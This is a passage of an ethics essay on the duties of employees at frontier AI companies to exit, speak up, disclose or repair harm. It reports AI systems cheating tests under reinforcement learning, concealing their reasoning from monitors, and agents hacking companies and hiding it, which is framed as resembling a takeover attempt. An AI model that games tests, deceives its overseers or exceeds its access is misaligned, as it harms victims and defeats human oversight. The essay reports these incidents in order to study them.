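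Unlike Ana's firm, AI companies are fairly open about the danger. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. An investor who reads this can decline to buy the shares, but everybody else faces the danger anyway. Being open therefore defends the company against a charge of deception, but not against the charge of gambling with other people's lives.

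The best objection to premise 1 is that a careful company can make everyone safer by taking part. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) says such a company could study the most capable models, warn others about what it finds, and set standards that rivals copy. It cites Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying its safety precautions to what its models can do, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that slowing down now could make later progress more sudden, because computing power would keep accumulating.

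Suppose three careless companies would together create a 12% chance of catastrophe. A careful fourth company joins them, and its influence cuts the total to 10%, even though its own systems account for 3 of those 10 percentage points. Humanity is safer with the fourth company than without it. Carlsmith thinks something like this is probably true of Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also stresses that we have to consider what its staff would do otherwise. If the fourth company's engineers would instead have helped governments restrain the other three, the right comparison might be with 8% rather than 12%.

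In Gardner's example, an arms dealer can defend himself by citing his competitors only if he went into business to prevent their sales. By the same reasoning, a company that entered the AI race to make it safer has a defence that a company that entered for the money lacks. Carlsmith similarly rejects the excuse that others will build the technology anyway "and I want to be part of the action". But the two kinds of company are hard to tell apart. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Either motive gives a company reason to act the same way until safety becomes very expensive, and Carlsmith is wary of assuming that Anthropic would still do the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

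Some critics reject the whole defence. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and that since nobody knows where the precipice is, all work that brings it closer is "net irresponsible". This is a strong argument for stopping everyone, but it gives less reason to stop only the most careful company while the rest continue.

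A critic could reply that each company should do what it wants all of them to do. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would keep going even if Anthropic held back. That answer was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because Sam Altman has since said that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals.

Carlsmith thinks a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet, but he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. These views can be consistent, although one reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". For example, a city might be right to ban cars from its centre, but an ambulance driver shouldn't stop driving there before the ban starts. Whether the same reasoning applies to Anthropic depends on whether its work does enough good to justify continuing in the meantime.

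Premise 1 is probably true of some companies and not others, and it could become true of a company that started with good reasons. The careful company's defence works only if the company lowers the total risk and would stop if it no longer did. Most employees can't be certain whether their company meets this test, so they have to act on how likely they think it is.

### What the staff know

The best support for premise 2 is what people inside the companies say. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, which later dismissed him, both put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The July petition, which thezvi reprinted in full, warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control it, so its signers were aware of the danger.

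On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all. One of their two main worries was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat. The other was that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

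IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, in some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives were out of touch with the danger and would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and it might hold models back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

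Axios did not name the employees, which makes their claims hard to check. By Andrew Trask's July figures, the two companies have about 16,000 staff, so two dozen sources may not be typical. They also disagreed. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop.

That disagreement points to the best objection to premise 2, which is that an employee can know her work is dangerous without knowing that it is wrong. A surgeon knows that an operation may kill the patient, and Hubinger may think that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone and that his own work makes this less likely. If an employee has looked into the matter honestly and concluded that her company lowers the risk, she isn't knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if she is mistaken.

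Lepora and Goodin also count contributions to wrongdoing by people who should have known better, so an employee can't excuse herself by avoiding finding out what her company does. 80,000 Hours warns that most of her colleagues will sincerely praise the company but are a biased sample, because the company selects people who believe in it. It recommends judging a company by costly actions, such as where it spends its money, and not just by what its staff say.

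An employee's small share of the work also doesn't excuse her if the total harm is large enough. An anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes argued that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. The adviser had other reasons for thinking the job worthwhile, mainly that it would teach people things they could later use in safety work. But suppose 6,000 researchers together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which means 80 million deaths on average. Divided equally, that is about 13,000 deaths per researcher.

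### Does contributing create a duty?

Premise 3 is the least controversial. An engineer who trains a dangerous model contributes to the danger, intends to do her part and earns money from it, so every ground for Ana's duty also applies to the engineer. Everybody ought to help prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they work in AI, but a participant must sacrifice more to prevent it, just as the man who pushed the child into the water must sacrifice more than a bystander to save the child.

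A better objection is that an employee whose own work reduces the danger is already doing what a remedial duty would require. Carlsmith says that whether Anthropic does more good than harm is "not a decisive crux" for him, provided his own work there does good. He believes that people he knows are right to do safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful. He accepts that an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, so she needs a specific reason to think her own job has the opposite effect.

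Such a reason can justify her staying, but it doesn't settle her other duties. An evaluator whose work makes the company safer may still discover something that outsiders need to know, and she can't withhold it on the grounds that she has already done enough good.

### Acting before anyone settles the dispute

An employee who is unsure about premise 1 doesn't need the same confidence for every duty. Let *p* be her confidence that the work is wrong. Let *G* be the good an act would do if the work is wrong, *H* the harm the act would do if the work is in fact beneficial, and *C* the cost to her. The act is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *C*, which is the same as *p* > (*H* + *C*)/(*G* + *H*). With some invented values:

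| Act | *G* | *H* | *C* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording an objection | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Refusing a clause that bans criticism | 20 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| Saving enough to be able to leave | 20 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Resigning | 50 | 20 | 10 | 43% |
| Leaking confidential documents | 100 | 80 | 30 | 61% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that her company is acting wrongly should do everything in the first three rows, but not resign or leak. The exact numbers don't matter much. The acts in the first three rows require little confidence because they do almost no harm if the company turns out to be right, whereas a resignation could deprive a beneficial company of a good researcher, and a leak could give its designs to a careless one. The formula is also lenient towards the employee, because it gives full weight to her own losses even though participants should bear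 more than strangers.

Even when extinction is at stake, a small chance of wrongdoing probably isn't enough reason for her to resign. If her departure would do an enormous amount of good (*G*) when the company is harmful, it would probably do a similar amount of harm (*H*) when the company is beneficial. If *G* and *H* are equal, she needs just over 50% confidence that the company is harmful, however large they are. High stakes are a good reason to investigate further, but they don't show whether she should resign.

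The best time for an employee to refuse a gag clause is before she signs the contract, while the company is still trying to recruit her. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he would be allowed to write. He needs its approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A less sought-after applicant might not get such good terms. Refusing is much harder for a departing employee if the company can withhold her equity.

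An employee needs more than savings to stay able to leave. 80,000 Hours advises staff to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Carlsmith plans to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably, and says he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to go.

An employee can also decide beforehand what would change her mind. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that Carlsmith left, said in an interview that he would stop development if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were unsure about its aims, he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments to regulate. This makes sense for someone running a company, but it could allow development to continue indefinitely, since there is nearly always reason to doubt that a pause would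 work. An ordinary employee would do better to choose events she can recognise, such as her company releasing a model against the advice of its own evaluators.

### Victims today and a catastrophe still ahead

Some of the wrongs AI companies commit are not in doubt. The OpenAI agents that hacked into several companies in the summer of 2026 also tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ. The hacked companies are easy to identify, and somebody has to tell them what happened and pay for the damage.

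Staff who think frontier AI is good have the same duties here as those who think it is a reckless gamble. A builder who breaks a neighbour's window while working on a hospital still has to pay for it, even if the hospital will save hundreds of lives. The duties fall on fairly few people, mainly those who set up the tests, read the logs or decided when to notify the victims. Their strongest duty, like the builder's, is repair, beginning with an accurate account of what happened.

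If AI causes a catastrophe, by contrast, repair may come too late to help anyone. The duties that matter are those people must fulfil beforehand, and they fall on many more people, because thousands help make the systems more capable. They also depend much more on premise 1. An engineer can apologise to Hugging Face today without knowing whether AI will kill everyone, but she would need a much firmer opinion about that before deciding she must resign.

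Past incidents are also evidence about the larger risk. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in November 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thought the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, but if he is even partly right, outsiders need the details to judge how dangerous the next models will be. An engineer who plays down what she finds in the logs therefore wrongs the company that her employer's agents hacked and makes it harder for everyone else to judge whether the gamble is acceptable.

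### Five positions

Suppose an employee has investigated and thinks that premise 1 is probably true of her company. Which duty is strongest depends largely on her job:

| Position | Strongest duty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Exit | The work itself adds to the danger |
| Safety evaluator | Disclosure | Others rely on what she finds |
| Support or product employee | Voice | It costs little and needs no secret knowledge |
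| Executive | Repair | He can change what the company does |
| Former employee with equity | Repair | She still gains from the work |

**Capabilities researchers** have the weakest claim to be limiting the harm. 80,000 Hours recommends, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. In its view, making models larger speeds up progress the most, and building applications does so less. A researcher might meet her duty by moving to a safety team, but if the company won't allow that, she should leave.

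Rob Wiblin told AI staff in October 2026 that helping to improve capabilities "looks worse than before", especially if it brings forward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Many technical staff, including Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, now think AI may be able to take over AI research as early as 2027. If they are right, researchers will soon have less power over their employers. In the formal model of exit and voice, *L*, the value of the researcher's support, falls as AI learns to do her job. If she is going to threaten to leave, she therefore has a reason to do so soon, preferably with others.

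**Safety evaluators** are in almost the opposite position. Their duty to leave is usually weaker, because their departure could make the company more dangerous, but they know things few other people do. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". Their work can also mislead. Wiblin argued that safety evaluations need a "credibility revolution" to stop giving the public a false picture. An evaluator whose name is on a reassuring report she doesn't believe is in much the same position as Boisjoly was when managers used his explanations to impress the commission.

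An evaluator's duty of disclosure begins with her own reports. She should state what she tested, what she couldn't test and how confident she is, and refuse to sign a summary that leaves out the worst result. If her managers rewrite her report, she should tell the board, an authorised outside evaluator or a public authority before she considers going to a newspaper. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that she should also get written permission before talking to outside evaluators.

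*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that even safety research at these companies does more harm than good, and that people who care about safety should stop endorsing it. This is too sweeping, but it has some basis. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the whole field. Even so, 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind reduces risk overall. Carlsmith also worries that his presence at Anthropic will suggest that he endorses everything the company does, and he published his disagreements partly to prevent this. The presence of an evaluator who can't speak as openly reassures people more than his does.

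**Support and product employees**, such as salespeople, designers and recruiters, may have less of a duty to leave than leading researchers do, because each of them usually adds less to the danger. They also seldom have information that would justify going to outsiders. 80,000 Hours still advises people to avoid most such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

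Staff in roles such as sales can object almost as easily as anyone else. A salesperson can sign a petition, ask at a staff meeting what evidence shows that the next model is safe, and refuse to tell customers something she doubts. If she becomes confident that the company is making the world more dangerous, she has less reason to stay than an evaluator, because no safety work depends on her. But she may not be able to afford to leave as soon as a researcher with valuable shares could.

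**Executives** can decide for themselves to delay a training run, hold back a model, pay the victims of an attack, or release staff from gag clauses, so their strongest duty is repair, particularly work to reduce the danger. They also can't plead ignorance. Wiblin notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that he has written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

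Someone who believes this should want others to be able to stop him if his judgement fails. Wiblin criticised Anthropic's draft bill for this reason. It would let the federal government halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court that a risk was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has good reason to fear that a hostile administration would abuse wider powers. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, which would make it harder for any single official to block action.

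An executive may fear that shareholders would replace him with someone less careful if he held back. This is an argument for staying to limit the harm, and like anyone else who makes it, he should have to name the measures he stayed to secure. If he can't secure them, he has a serious duty to resign, because his resignation would send a stronger signal than almost anyone else's.

**Former employees with equity** can no longer refuse tasks or resign, but they may know something worth disclosing. They also gain whenever their old company's shares rise, even if they think its work is wrong. Their most distinctive duty is to give up the part of that gain that came from the wrongdoing.

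Equity can also bias people who still work there. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why Carlsmith would accept shares that might lose value if he found that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept the shares for the time being, because the money could support charities, his family and his own independence. He planned to give them up later if he changed his mind. Another Anthropic employee said his equity barely affected his decisions, and someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

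Another commenter thought owning shares might make a speaker's warning more persuasive to colleagues, who would see that the speaker stood to lose money too. Outsiders tend instead to suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the product is. A former employee who wants the public to believe her therefore has a further reason to give up her shares.

An Anthropic employee can sell her shares more easily now that the public can trade them. But selling only transfers them to someone else, so it repairs nothing unless she uses the proceeds to reduce the danger or help its victims. If she knows secret information that would lower the price, selling before it is public could be insider trading. She should get legal advice and confirm that the information has lawfully become public before she sells, even if the shares are worth much less by then.
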